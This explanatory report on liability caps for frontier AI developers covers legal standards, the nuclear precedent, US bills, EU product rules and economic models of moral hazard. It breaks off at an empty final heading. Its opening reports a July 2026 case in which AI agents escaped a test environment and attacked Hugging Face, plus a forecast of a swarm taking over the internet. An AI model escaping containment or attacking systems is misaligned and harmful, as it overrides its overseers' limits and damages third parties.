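# Liability Caps for Frontier AI: Moral Hazard and the Race Between Developers

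## What is a liability cap, and who wants one for frontier AI?

A liability cap is a legal limit on the total damages a company must pay for an incident. If an accident causes $50 billion of harm and the cap is $10 billion, the company pays $10 billion, and the victims, their insurers or taxpayers bear the rest. Legislatures have capped liability for nuclear reactors, oil spills and shipping. Since 2025, American lawmakers and AI companies have argued over whether something similar should protect frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

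The argument over caps owes most of its current intensity to an incident in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he warned that in 6 to 12 months a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast and may be badly off. But if the damage came anywhere near that size, almost any cap a legislature might plausibly choose would leave most of the loss with people other than the developer.

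### What liability is for

Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue whoever caused it. It serves two purposes, compensation and deterrence. When a delivery van backs through a shop window, the damages pay for new glass, and the prospect of paying again gives the delivery company a reason to fit a rear camera. A cap can affect the two purposes separately. A government could top up capped damages so that every victim was fully compensated, but this would give the company no additional reason to prevent the next incident.

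How much a company owes also depends on the standard a court applies. Under negligence, a company is liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a parked car while texting would be liable, but one whose well-kept tire bursts without warning probably would not. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it was careless, just as a tiger's owner owes damages if it bites someone, however good the fence. Courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for unusually dangerous activities, and the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) names blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals as the closest comparisons to frontier AI.

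Product liability falls between the two standards, because the victim need not prove carelessness but must usually prove that the product was defective. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, uses the example of a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can then sue the maker. The bill it announced, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products. A one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee gives the deterrence argument for this classification, which is that developers would treat safety as a priority rather than secondary to reaching the market quickly.

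The liability standard matters for caps because of the distinction between care, which is how cautiously someone does something, and activity level, which is how much of it they do. A careful driver who covers 50,000 miles a year will cause more accidents than an equally careful driver who covers 5,000. Under negligence law the first driver owes nothing for the extra accidents, because each mile was driven carefully, whereas strict liability would make that driver pay for them. Hawthorne raises the AI version of this problem in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*: if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties, negligence may not be an adequate framework. A developer could take every reasonable precaution, train ever larger models, and owe nothing for the remaining danger. A cap on strict liability therefore removes more liability than the same cap on negligence,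 since strict liability covers more harm to begin with.

Liability corrects what economists call an externality, a harm that an activity causes to people who had no part in the decision to carry it out, such as smoke from a wood stove that fills a neighbor's bedroom. Damages make the stove's owner pay for that harm. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss, as when a driver with a full damage waiver squeezes a rental car into a space they would never try with their own. Tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss. For example, a candle left burning overnight usually does almost no harm, but it can burn down the building.

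A developer with capped liability still pays in full for incidents whose damages fall below the cap. Any loss above the cap becomes an externality again, a cost that falls on others. So the moral hazard that critics fear concerns the precautions that matter only in a catastrophe. The developer would have the same reason as before to stop its chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice to one customer.

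### Caps, immunity, safe harbors and channeling

People in this debate often use "liability shield" for several different arrangements. Full immunity removes the duty to pay, while a cap limits how much a company must pay. A conditional cap, or safe harbor, is a cap or immunity that a company receives only if it meets stated requirements. Channeling places all liability on one party, such as the operator of a plant, so that victims know whom to sue and suppliers don't each have to buy insurance against the same accident. Channeling by itself does not limit the amount of liability.

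Suppose a rogue agent does $50 billion of harm, and a court applying ordinary law would hold the developer liable for $40 billion and the business that deployed the agent liable for $10 billion.

| Arrangement | What the developer owes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary law, no limit | $40 billion |
| Cap of $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Full immunity | Nothing |
| Conditional cap of $10 billion | $10 billion if it met the requirements, $40 billion if it did not |
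| Channeling to the developer, no cap | $50 billion |

The ordinary-law row leaves out a good deal of uncertainty. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists four parties who might share responsibility for one incident: the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that customized and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. Deciding who should pay is even harder if a business builds its agent on an open model, which anyone can download and run.

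*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, sorts the policy options differently. The stick is ordinary tort liability. The carrot is immunity in exchange for safeguards such as outside audits and public disclosures. The net is a fund that pays victims quickly without requiring proof of fault. A legislature can combine them, roughly as the best-known American example does.

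### The nuclear precedent

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private companies were reluctant to build reactors that might expose them to ruinous claims. The Act requires the operator of each large reactor site to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors (about $166 million with a surcharge for legal costs), in installments of no more than about $25 million a year. With some 95 reactors in the pool, these contributions could reach nearly $16 billion, bringing the total with insurance to a little over $16 billion. Operators are not liable beyond that total. The Act commits Congress to consider further compensation but does not guarantee any. The insurance also covers suppliers and others whom victims might sue, so compensation comes from one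 source even when several parties are at fault, a loose form of channeling. These dollar figures date from adjustments that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made in 2023 and 2024, and Congress has since extended the scheme to 2065.

The AI policy researcher Cristian Trout has proposed a comparable bargain for frontier developers, with limited liability and compulsory insurance. If damage reached $200 billion, in line with Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions, a cap the size of the nuclear one would cover well under a tenth of it. Whether this is an argument against the cap depends on how much a developer could pay without one.

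### What Bessent refused, and what the companies had asked for

The most prominent statement against limiting AI liability came from the Trump administration. On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not give the labs "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for" (Bracken 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He said the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." He repeated the point on CNBC about a week later, asking viewers to imagine labs that announced a 10% chance of an extinction-level event and then wanted to be relieved of the liability (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, had recently put the chance that AI could wipe out humanity within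 a decade at up to 10%. Bessent also said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

This description of the companies' request does not match the essay Amodei had written three days before the hearing. The essay proposed that rival labs agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements to restrain competition. The essay therefore asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). Such a waiver would protect the companies from collusion charges, but a hospital or a bank that lost money to a rogue agent could still sue for damages.

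Other current and former officials criticized the antitrust request itself. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of it, and Alvaro Bedoya, a former commissioner, saw it as a call for a cartel. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not think a waiver was necessary. These points are reasonable to debate, but they concern competition and don't directly affect who pays after an accident.

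Bessent's charge does have some basis elsewhere, because some people do want to limit AI developers' liability. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers from liability for "critical harms" such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which concerns AI that doctors, lawyers and financial advisers use in their work. It would protect developers from a range of civil suits if they met disclosure requirements, according to an NBC News report adapted by the unofficial site NBC News Clone. On the published record, Bessent was wrong to treat the call for a slowdown as a request for such limits.

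### Whether existing law is enough

Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland's (2026) Bloomberg article *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. On October 9 the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, and threatened unspecified consequences for those that did not.

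This position is weak because existing law may not cover the harms in question. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts without a human instruction to break in. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that under current law nobody would be held responsible (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, likewise found that existing law may offer no clear-cut answer. Eastland adds that courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be, and that the developer and the customer both shape what a model does.

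An administration that rejects both liability caps and new legislation could therefore still end up with something close to a cap. No statute would limit damages, but victims might be unable to prove that anyone was liable.

The administration's position may also have shifted. In November the Super Intelligence Force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site and so not the strongest source. If the report is right, this is a modest safe harbor, because it covers penalties from regulators but not private victims' claims for damages.

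### Proposals to extend liability

Several members of Congress want a statute that would do the opposite of a cap and hold AI firms liable for their models' actions. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued for this at a Senate hearing on September 30. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes his position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. The next day Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act.

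The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes its tests for liability. Operators of an agent would face criminal and civil liability if they knew it would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face both if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. The test for developers is close to negligence, so a company with reasonable safeguards would not be liable. Criminal liability may matter more for deterrence, because neither a cap on damages nor bankruptcy would spare executives the prison terms that Murphy said they could face.

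Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would go further on the civil side. Her draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported on October 7 in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties have the most to gain. A company that buys access to a model signs a contract that may limit its claims, while a business whose network is wrecked by someone else's agent has signed nothing and may have no obvious defendant. According to Stanciuc, the draft would make a developer responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care, which amounts to strict liability.

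An older bill, the AI LEAD Act, would extend liability through product law. Hawley introduced it in September 2025 with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill would let the federal attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties sue developers for defective design, failure to warn or breach of an express warranty. The committee argues that companies could keep developing beneficial AI systems under the bill.

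The most detailed text comes from outside Congress. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote a model bill for state legislatures, the ARCH Act. Under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, developing, training and releasing a frontier model would count as an abnormally dangerous activity, and the developer would be strictly liable for any catastrophic harm the model caused. The bill defines catastrophic harm as any of the following, with the deaths, injuries and property damage counted over a single event or a 12-month period:

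- the death of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of damage to property

The death threshold is close to the one at which the Illinois bill would remove liability. Below these levels, ordinary law would still apply, so a developer whose model caused 60 deaths would face the usual arguments about negligence and defects.

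Coverage is limited to frontier developers, defined as those that have used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) in a training run and control a model capable of harm on this scale. If several such developers contributed to a model, each would be liable for the whole sum and could then recover shares from the others. Developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that allow others to run and modify it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the model acted on its own.

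The bill also contains a form of channeling. It would exempt deployers, cloud providers, universities and end users from liability under the Act, and bar developers from shifting that liability to them by contract. A victim could still sue a deployer under other laws. The bill does not limit private damages. Its only cap, $5 million per violation, applies to civil penalties that a state attorney general may seek, but there is no cap when the harm involves critical infrastructure.

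None of these proposals was law in early December 2026, and no federal statute capped what a frontier developer might owe.

### The European Union drops an old ceiling

The EU is about to end its member states' option to cap producers' liability for defective products. Its 1985 directive allowed each state to limit a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, provided the limit was at least 70 million European currency units (later euros). Germany set its cap at €85 million. Under Article 15 of the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, national law may not limit what a company owes to an injured person. The new directive also expressly covers software, including AI systems.

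This changes less for frontier developers than it may seem to. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, and a claimant must still show a defect. A business that lost a week's revenue to a power cut caused by an AI system would have no claim under it. In most member states, a producer can also avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A frontier developer might well try that defense after a failure nobody had seen before.

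### The two positions

Critics argue that a cap would shift catastrophic losses from the companies that decide how fast to scale to people who have no say in that decision. They say a developer with capped liability has less reason to spend money preventing harm beyond the cap, and more reason to try to build the next model first. They add that the largest firms would gain most, because only they could otherwise be made to pay more than the cap.

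Defenders of caps reply that liability is already capped in practice for a company that would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a catastrophe. On this view, victims would lose little that they could have collected, and legislators can demand insurance or stronger safeguards in return for a cap.

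## How would a cap change what a developer spends on safety?

The critics' main claim is that a developer with capped liability would spend less on preventing a catastrophe. This holds in the standard economic model of accidents, where spending falls, sometimes to nothing, and expected harm can rise by much more than the company saves. How far spending falls depends on how well safety work reduces risk, which nobody knows precisely.

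### The accident model

The model weighs the cost of taking care against the expected loss from the accidents that remain. Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing $100,000 counts as $10,000. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example in which an accident would do 100 of harm. The chance of an accident is 15% if a company takes no care, 10% with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8% with high care, which costs 6. The cost of care plus the expected harm comes to 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best for society. Moving from moderate to high care would cost 3 more but reduce expected harm by only 2.

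A company that is strictly liable for all the harm faces the same three totals, so it also chooses moderate care. In Shavell's example, a liability cap of 50 changes the company's totals to 7.5, 8 and 10, making no care the cheapest choice. The accident is as harmful as before and the precaution works just as well, but it now costs the company more than it saves in liability.

In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) models a company that picks its spending on care, x, to minimize x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending and h is the harm. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000. A legal cap has the same effect. A company that will never pay the whole harm replaces h with its effective exposure, E, the most it can lose in an incident, which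 is the smallest of the harm, its assets and any cap.

The company therefore minimizes x + p(x)E. It keeps spending on safety until one more dollar would cut its own expected loss by no more than a dollar. Each additional dollar saves less than the one before, because a sensible company buys the most effective precautions first.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year if the developer spends nothing on prevention. Suppose also that each $200 million spent on prevention cuts the remaining chance by about 63%. The chance is then p(x) = 1% × e^(−x/0.2), where x is prevention spending in billions of dollars.

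The next dollar of spending then saves the company 0.05E × e^(−x/0.2) dollars of expected loss. Setting this equal to one gives the spending it chooses, x = 0.2 × ln(0.05E), and the chance that remains is 0.2/E. If E is 20 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, so the company spends nothing. For a company rich enough to pay everything, the results are:

| Rule | Safety spending | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Company's expected damages | Expected loss to others |
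|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 0.78 | 0.02% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Cap of 100 | 0.32 | 0.2% | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Cap of 20 | 0 | 1% | 10 | 0.2 | 9.8 |

The company's expected damages are the same in every row. A lower cap reduces what it pays after a catastrophe, but catastrophes become more likely in the same proportion. The company's gain is the safety spending it avoids. With a cap of 100, it saves 0.46 a year, while victims, their insurers and taxpayers bear 1.8 of expected loss that they did not bear before. With a cap of 20, it saves 0.78 and they bear 9.8.

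These results depend a good deal on the assumed curve. With this curve, cutting the company's exposure to a tenth makes a catastrophe ten times as likely. If doubling the spending always halved the chance of a catastrophe, the same cut would make one only about three times as likely.

These results depend even more on how much risk a dollar of safety work removes. If it took 10, rather than 0.2, to cut the risk by 63%, the first dollar would be worth spending only for a company with more than 1,000 at stake. Even a fully liable developer would spend nothing, so a cap would not change its precautions. At the other extreme, if safety were very cheap, the risk would be tiny with or without a cap. A cap does the most harm in between, when precautions are worth buying for a fully liable company but not for a capped one.

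Economists largely agree on the shape of this reasoning, but there is hardly any evidence for the numbers. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses a similar curve, with a baseline 1% chance of human extinction over about a decade. Jones assumes that no amount of money can remove half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove only half of the rest. These assumptions are far more pessimistic about safety spending than those in the table. Jones still finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most scenarios because so many lives are at stake, though the best amount can be zero when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

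### Small accidents and catastrophes

The worked example has only one size of accident, but real developers cause small harms far more often than large ones. A cap leaves the incentive to prevent the small ones intact. In an example from Shavell, a company has a 10% chance of an accident, which does 100 of harm four times in five and 500 otherwise, so the expected harm is 18. If the law limits damages to 100, the company's expected liability is only 10. It will then refuse to pay 14 for a precaution that would prevent the accident altogether, although the precaution would avoid 18 of expected harm. Shavell also describes a nuclear plant owner deciding whether to add another concrete shell around the reactor core. The shell would help only in a catastrophe whose cost far exceeded the owner's wealth, so the owner has little financial reason to build it.

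The problem is worse for precautions that make a disaster smaller without making it less likely. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) gives lifeboats as an example. The paper treats legal caps and limited assets as the same problem, and finds that as the cap falls, a company's spending on such measures stays at the efficient level until the cap reaches a certain point, then drops to zero.

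An AI version might be an emergency system that shuts down a rogue agent across many data centers. Suppose the system costs 0.3 a year and the chance of an incident is 1% a year with or without it. An incident does 50 of harm with the system and 1,000 without it. A developer with a cap of 100 would install the system, because 0.3 plus 1% of 50 is 0.8, less than the 1.0 it would expect to pay without it. With a cap of 60, the developer would expect to pay only 0.6 without the system, so it would not install it, and expected harm would rise from 0.5 to 10. The developer gains from installing the system only if the cap is above 80, so a cap can be well above the harm that remains after good precautions and still be too low.

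Dari Mattiacci and de Geest also find that a cap can have the opposite effect. If a company can spend separately on preventing accidents (a ship's radar, for example) and on limiting the damage (lifeboats), it may skip the damage control and then spend more than is efficient on prevention, because every accident now costs it the full cap.

Once harm passes the cap, the company pays nothing for additional harm. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that a company whose AI system had killed a million people would likewise have no financial reason to care about further victims, because the damages would already have bankrupted it. A cap lowers that point to an amount the legislature chooses. A developer with a $10 billion cap would owe the same damages for an $11 billion accident as for a $1 trillion one.

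Customers also punish companies for small failures, whatever the law on damages. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies bear the cost of such errors, so they will pay more for a safer model, but the supplier may still invest too little because it doesn't capture all the benefit of its safety work. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risks.

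Market pressure is a weaker substitute for damages when the victims are not the developer's customers. A hospital that an escaped agent attacks may never have bought anything from the developer, so it has no business to withdraw. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that markets do least to discipline companies for catastrophes that harm people other than their customers. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning does not depend on insurance.

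### How much a developer does, as well as how carefully

Besides how much care to take, a developer decides how many models to train, how large to make them and how widely to release them. Shavell adds this activity level to the formula. If z is the number of times a company carries out an activity and b(z) is its benefit, the best outcome for society maximizes b(z) − z(x + p(x)h). The company should do more only while the additional benefit exceeds the cost of care plus the expected harm.

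Suppose the table above describes a single training program that the developer can run or cancel. Under full liability, the program costs the company 0.98 in safety spending and expected damages. With a cap of 100 it costs 0.52, and with a cap of 20 only 0.2. A program that would earn 0.6 before these costs would go ahead under either cap, but not under full liability. With the cap of 100, the combined cost to the company and everyone else is 2.32, so the program has an expected net loss of about 1.7.

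A rule requiring care would fix part of this distortion. If a regulator made the developer spend 0.78 despite the cap of 100, the program would cost it about 0.8, close to the 0.98 it would cost under full liability. But if care cannot remove much of the risk, the distortion remains large. Suppose half of the original 1% chance is permanent, as in Jones's baseline. The program then carries at least 5 of expected harm, of which a developer with a cap of 100 would pay 0.5. More care cannot close that gap, because the remaining risk comes from running the program at all. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability's main advantage is that it directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI. A low cap would give up much of that advantage.

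The effect of a cap also depends on the legal standard. Under a cap, negligence sustains spending on care better than strict liability does, although it does little to limit activity even without a cap. Suppose courts in the worked example treat spending of 0.78 as reasonable care. A developer can spend that and owe nothing, or spend less and risk paying up to the cap. Taking reasonable care is cheaper as long as the cap is above about 370. A cap of 500 would therefore leave spending at 0.78 under negligence but reduce it to 0.64 under strict liability. At a cap of 100, the developer would choose to be negligent and spend 0.32, the same as under strict liability. Shavell (1986) explains that negligence sustains spending better because reasonable care removes liability entirely, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely.

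### Why limited losses favor riskier choices

A cap also changes which project looks best to a developer. Suppose a developer can release a model to a small group of customers and earn 5 for certain, or release it to everyone and earn 15 but run a 1% chance of causing 1,000 of harm. The expected harm from the wide release is 10, so both options are worth 5 on average, and a fully liable developer would have no reason to prefer either.

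With a cap of 100, the wide release is worth 14 to the developer, because its expected damages are only 1. A bolder plan that earns 25 with a 2% chance of the same catastrophe is also worth 5 on average to society, but it is worth 23 to the developer. Among plans of equal average value to society, the capped developer prefers the most dangerous one, because it keeps the full profit when things go well and other people bear most of the loss when they go badly. Managers who are neither reckless nor dishonest would make the same choice if they compared plans by the company's own average return.

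### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out regulation. If a safety agency required spending of at least 0.5, the chance of catastrophe in the worked example could not rise above about 0.08%, however low the cap. Shavell finds in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that it is generally best to use both liability and regulation, partly because some companies escape lawsuits or cannot pay. A cap is therefore less dangerous where regulation is strong, but the United States has no general federal safety requirements for frontier models. The model also leaves out rivals, who might give a developer reasons to hurry.

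This calculation assumes that courts always hold the responsible company liable. If the developer expected to escape liability half the time, perhaps because victims could not prove their case, its effective exposure would fall from 1,000 to 500 and the chance of catastrophe would double. The usual remedy in the economics of law is to double the damages in the cases that succeed, but a cap at or below the harm would prevent that.

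The company would also lose customers, staff and investors after a catastrophe. If it faced a cap of 20 and stood to lose 80 in business, it would have 100 at stake and would behave as in the middle row of the table. This is a fair objection to the bleakest row, although a company might recover its business more easily than its victims recovered their losses.

The worked example also assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average outcomes. A company that dislikes risk would take more care than a risk-neutral one. Risk aversion also provides one reasonable argument for limiting damages. Shavell shows that if a risk-averse company cannot buy insurance, damages should be somewhat lower than the harm, because a small reduction lowers its risk and barely weakens its incentives. The argument does not justify a cap at a tenth of the harm, and it no longer applies if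 the company can buy insurance. Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, finds that when people are risk-averse, some who could not pay for all the harm they might cause take more care than some who could, so care does not always rise with exposure. Trout, however, treats firms as typically risk-neutral.

Finally, the example assumes that the developer knows the probabilities, which no real developer does. Suppose it believes that the chance of catastrophe without precautions is 0.1% when the truth is 1%. Even with full liability it would then spend only 0.32, the same as if it had judged the risk correctly under a cap of 100. With both the mistake and the cap, it would spend nothing. Trout thinks overconfidence is common among the founders of AI companies, which would make a cap more harmful than the table implies.

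Shavell raises the opposite possibility, that a company never considers some freak accident. Limiting its liability for that accident then cannot weaken its precautions. But a rule based on this idea would reward companies for not looking for risks and encourage them to deceive courts about what they had foreseen. The idea fits frontier AI especially badly, because the heads of the leading companies have publicly warned about the catastrophes in question.

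## Does unlimited liability deter a company that could not pay?

Unlimited liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A cap above that amount does not change the company's behavior, while a lower cap gives it less reason to be careful. Defenders of caps are therefore right that a cap would not weaken deterrence for a small startup, but they are mostly wrong about a developer that could pay hundreds of billions of dollars. At least one company has become able to pay that much since the debate began.

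### Bankruptcy as a cap

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. Shavell applies the term to anyone whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause, not only to those with no money. Examples are a hotel owner whose building burns down with guests inside and a large drug maker whose product has serious side effects.

In Shavell's 1986 model of strict liability, a company with very few assets takes no care, and above some threshold, care rises with assets. A shortage of assets also encourages too much of the risky activity itself. For example, an electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it cannot lose more than the $100 million.

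In the worked example, a developer with $100 billion in assets and unlimited liability spends $320 million a year on safety, which leaves a 0.2% yearly chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. A $150 billion cap changes nothing, because the company could pay only $100 billion anyway. With a $60 billion cap, the company cuts its safety spending to $220 million, and the yearly chance of catastrophe rises to 0.33%. The company saves about $100 million a year, while expected annual harm rises from $2 billion to $3.3 billion.

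The same cap affects companies of different wealth very differently:

| Company's assets | Chance with no cap | Chance with a cap of 150 | Chance with a cap of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.33% |
| 500 | 0.04% | 0.13% | 0.33% |

The claim that unlimited liability is an illusion is true of the poorest company, which neither cap affects, but not of the richest, which would become about eight times as likely to cause a catastrophe under the lower cap.

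The table assumes strict liability. Under negligence, the company with 500 would take reasonable care and spend the full 0.78. Carelessness becomes cheaper than reasonable care below about 370, so a cap of 150 would lead the company to be careless. Its chance of causing a catastrophe would then rise almost sevenfold, from 0.02% to 0.13%, compared with a little over threefold under strict liability.

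Trout reports a finding by the economist T. Randolph Beard that limited assets also subsidize precautions, because money a company spends on safety is money that victims could otherwise have taken in a bankruptcy. In theory the subsidy could even lead to too much care. But it hardly matters for rare disasters, because at a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, a dollar of safety still costs the company about 99.8 cents.

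Company law also affects whose assets can be used to pay damages. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested, so a rich parent company could run its riskiest work through a thinly funded subsidiary and keep most of its wealth out of reach. Shavell discusses two remedies. The law can make a related party liable, as it does with employers for harm their employees cause, or a court can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold a shareholder liable for the company's wrongs. Either remedy helps only if the related party or shareholder has money and some control over what the company does.

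### The case for a cap above solvency

If bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose, a legislature could set a cap higher than that limit and require insurance up to the cap. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed this for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers alone would be strictly liable for these events. The cap would be "well above the expected solvency" of the companies it covered.

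A liability cap of 200 has no effect by itself on a company with assets of 100. If the company must insure the other 100, and its premiums fall when it takes more care, it behaves as though it had 200 at stake. In the worked example, the insurance requirement reduces the chance of catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. Insurers may not be able to judge a developer's care well enough to set premiums this way.

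Trout gave several reasons for having a cap. Without one, premiums for such large and uncertain risks would be prohibitive. AI may also bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer, which Trout saw as a reason to keep premiums affordable. The most contestable reason was that safety spending on rare catastrophes probably responds little to higher stakes. If so, a cap much greater than about $200 billion would reduce AI development without making it more careful. Trout offered the $200 billion figure as an example and did not derive it.

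On the curve in the worked example, additional liability does improve safety. Raising a company's exposure from 200 to 1,000 increases its safety spending from 0.46 to 0.78 and cuts the chance of catastrophe by four fifths. But the curve assumes that a company can always buy more safety. Suppose instead that only one package of precautions exists, which costs 0.5 and cuts the chance from 1% to 0.2%. Any company with more than 62.5 at stake buys it, and liability beyond that level leads to no further precautions.

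In that case a higher cap affects only activity, but this can be a good result. With a cap of 200, the training program costs the developer 0.9 in precautions and expected damages, so the developer goes ahead if the program would earn 1.5. With full liability the program costs the developer 2.5, so the developer cancels it. The total cost to everyone is 2.5 under either rule, so cancelling is right unless the program brings other people benefits worth at least 1.

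Weil accepts that AI development may bring such benefits, but would pay for them directly with grants, tax credits or prizes. Letting developers impose risks on others is a poorly targeted subsidy, because it rewards dangerous projects along with useful ones. Weil also rejects the nuclear model for AI. Regulators know how to write rules that make reactors safe, so it matters less that operators do not bear the worst losses. Nobody yet knows how to write such rules for arbitrarily capable AI systems, so Weil wants developers or their insurers to bear the tail risk.

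### Trout's $20 billion test

By 2025 Trout had changed views on how much the judgment-proof problem matters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines whether frontier developers could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for a single company.

The large public companies would easily have avoided bankruptcy. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and yearly revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Many startups, such as Mistral and Cohere, would plausibly have gone bankrupt. Their main assets were algorithms, brands and staff, which lose much of their value in a bankruptcy, and California law lets employees leave for a rival at once. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and thought Anthropic was the startup most likely to survive by raising more money, if its investors were not scared off.

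Trout also judged xAI better able to pay because Elon Musk, the world's richest person, backed it. This is less convincing, because a court could not normally make Musk pay the company's debts, so he would have to choose to do so.

Trout concluded that judgment-proofness was not the main distortion in the industry, which "came as a surprise." Trout gives more weight to the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, the ease with which rivals can copy safety research, and the damage that one company's accident would do to the whole industry's reputation. Even if OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion or $80 billion in cash against a major accident, Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently. If financial liability has so little influence on them, a cap might not change their behavior much either.

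Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, did not fund the research, according to the paper. The finding on judgment-proofness is somewhat more credible because it goes against the company's interest in selling insurance, since inability to pay is the textbook reason for making insurance compulsory. But the paper still recommends compulsory insurance on other grounds, and that recommendation serves the company's interest.

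A bigger weakness is that the test's $20 billion figure is based on what insurers might cover, and a catastrophe could cost far more. Amodei's forecast was in the hundreds of billions. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and notes that an AI system might help someone release a worse virus. No single company could pay for that. The post proposes making frontier developers jointly liable for whatever a bankrupt rival could not pay, which would also give them a reason to watch one another.

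### What the developers could pay in late 2026

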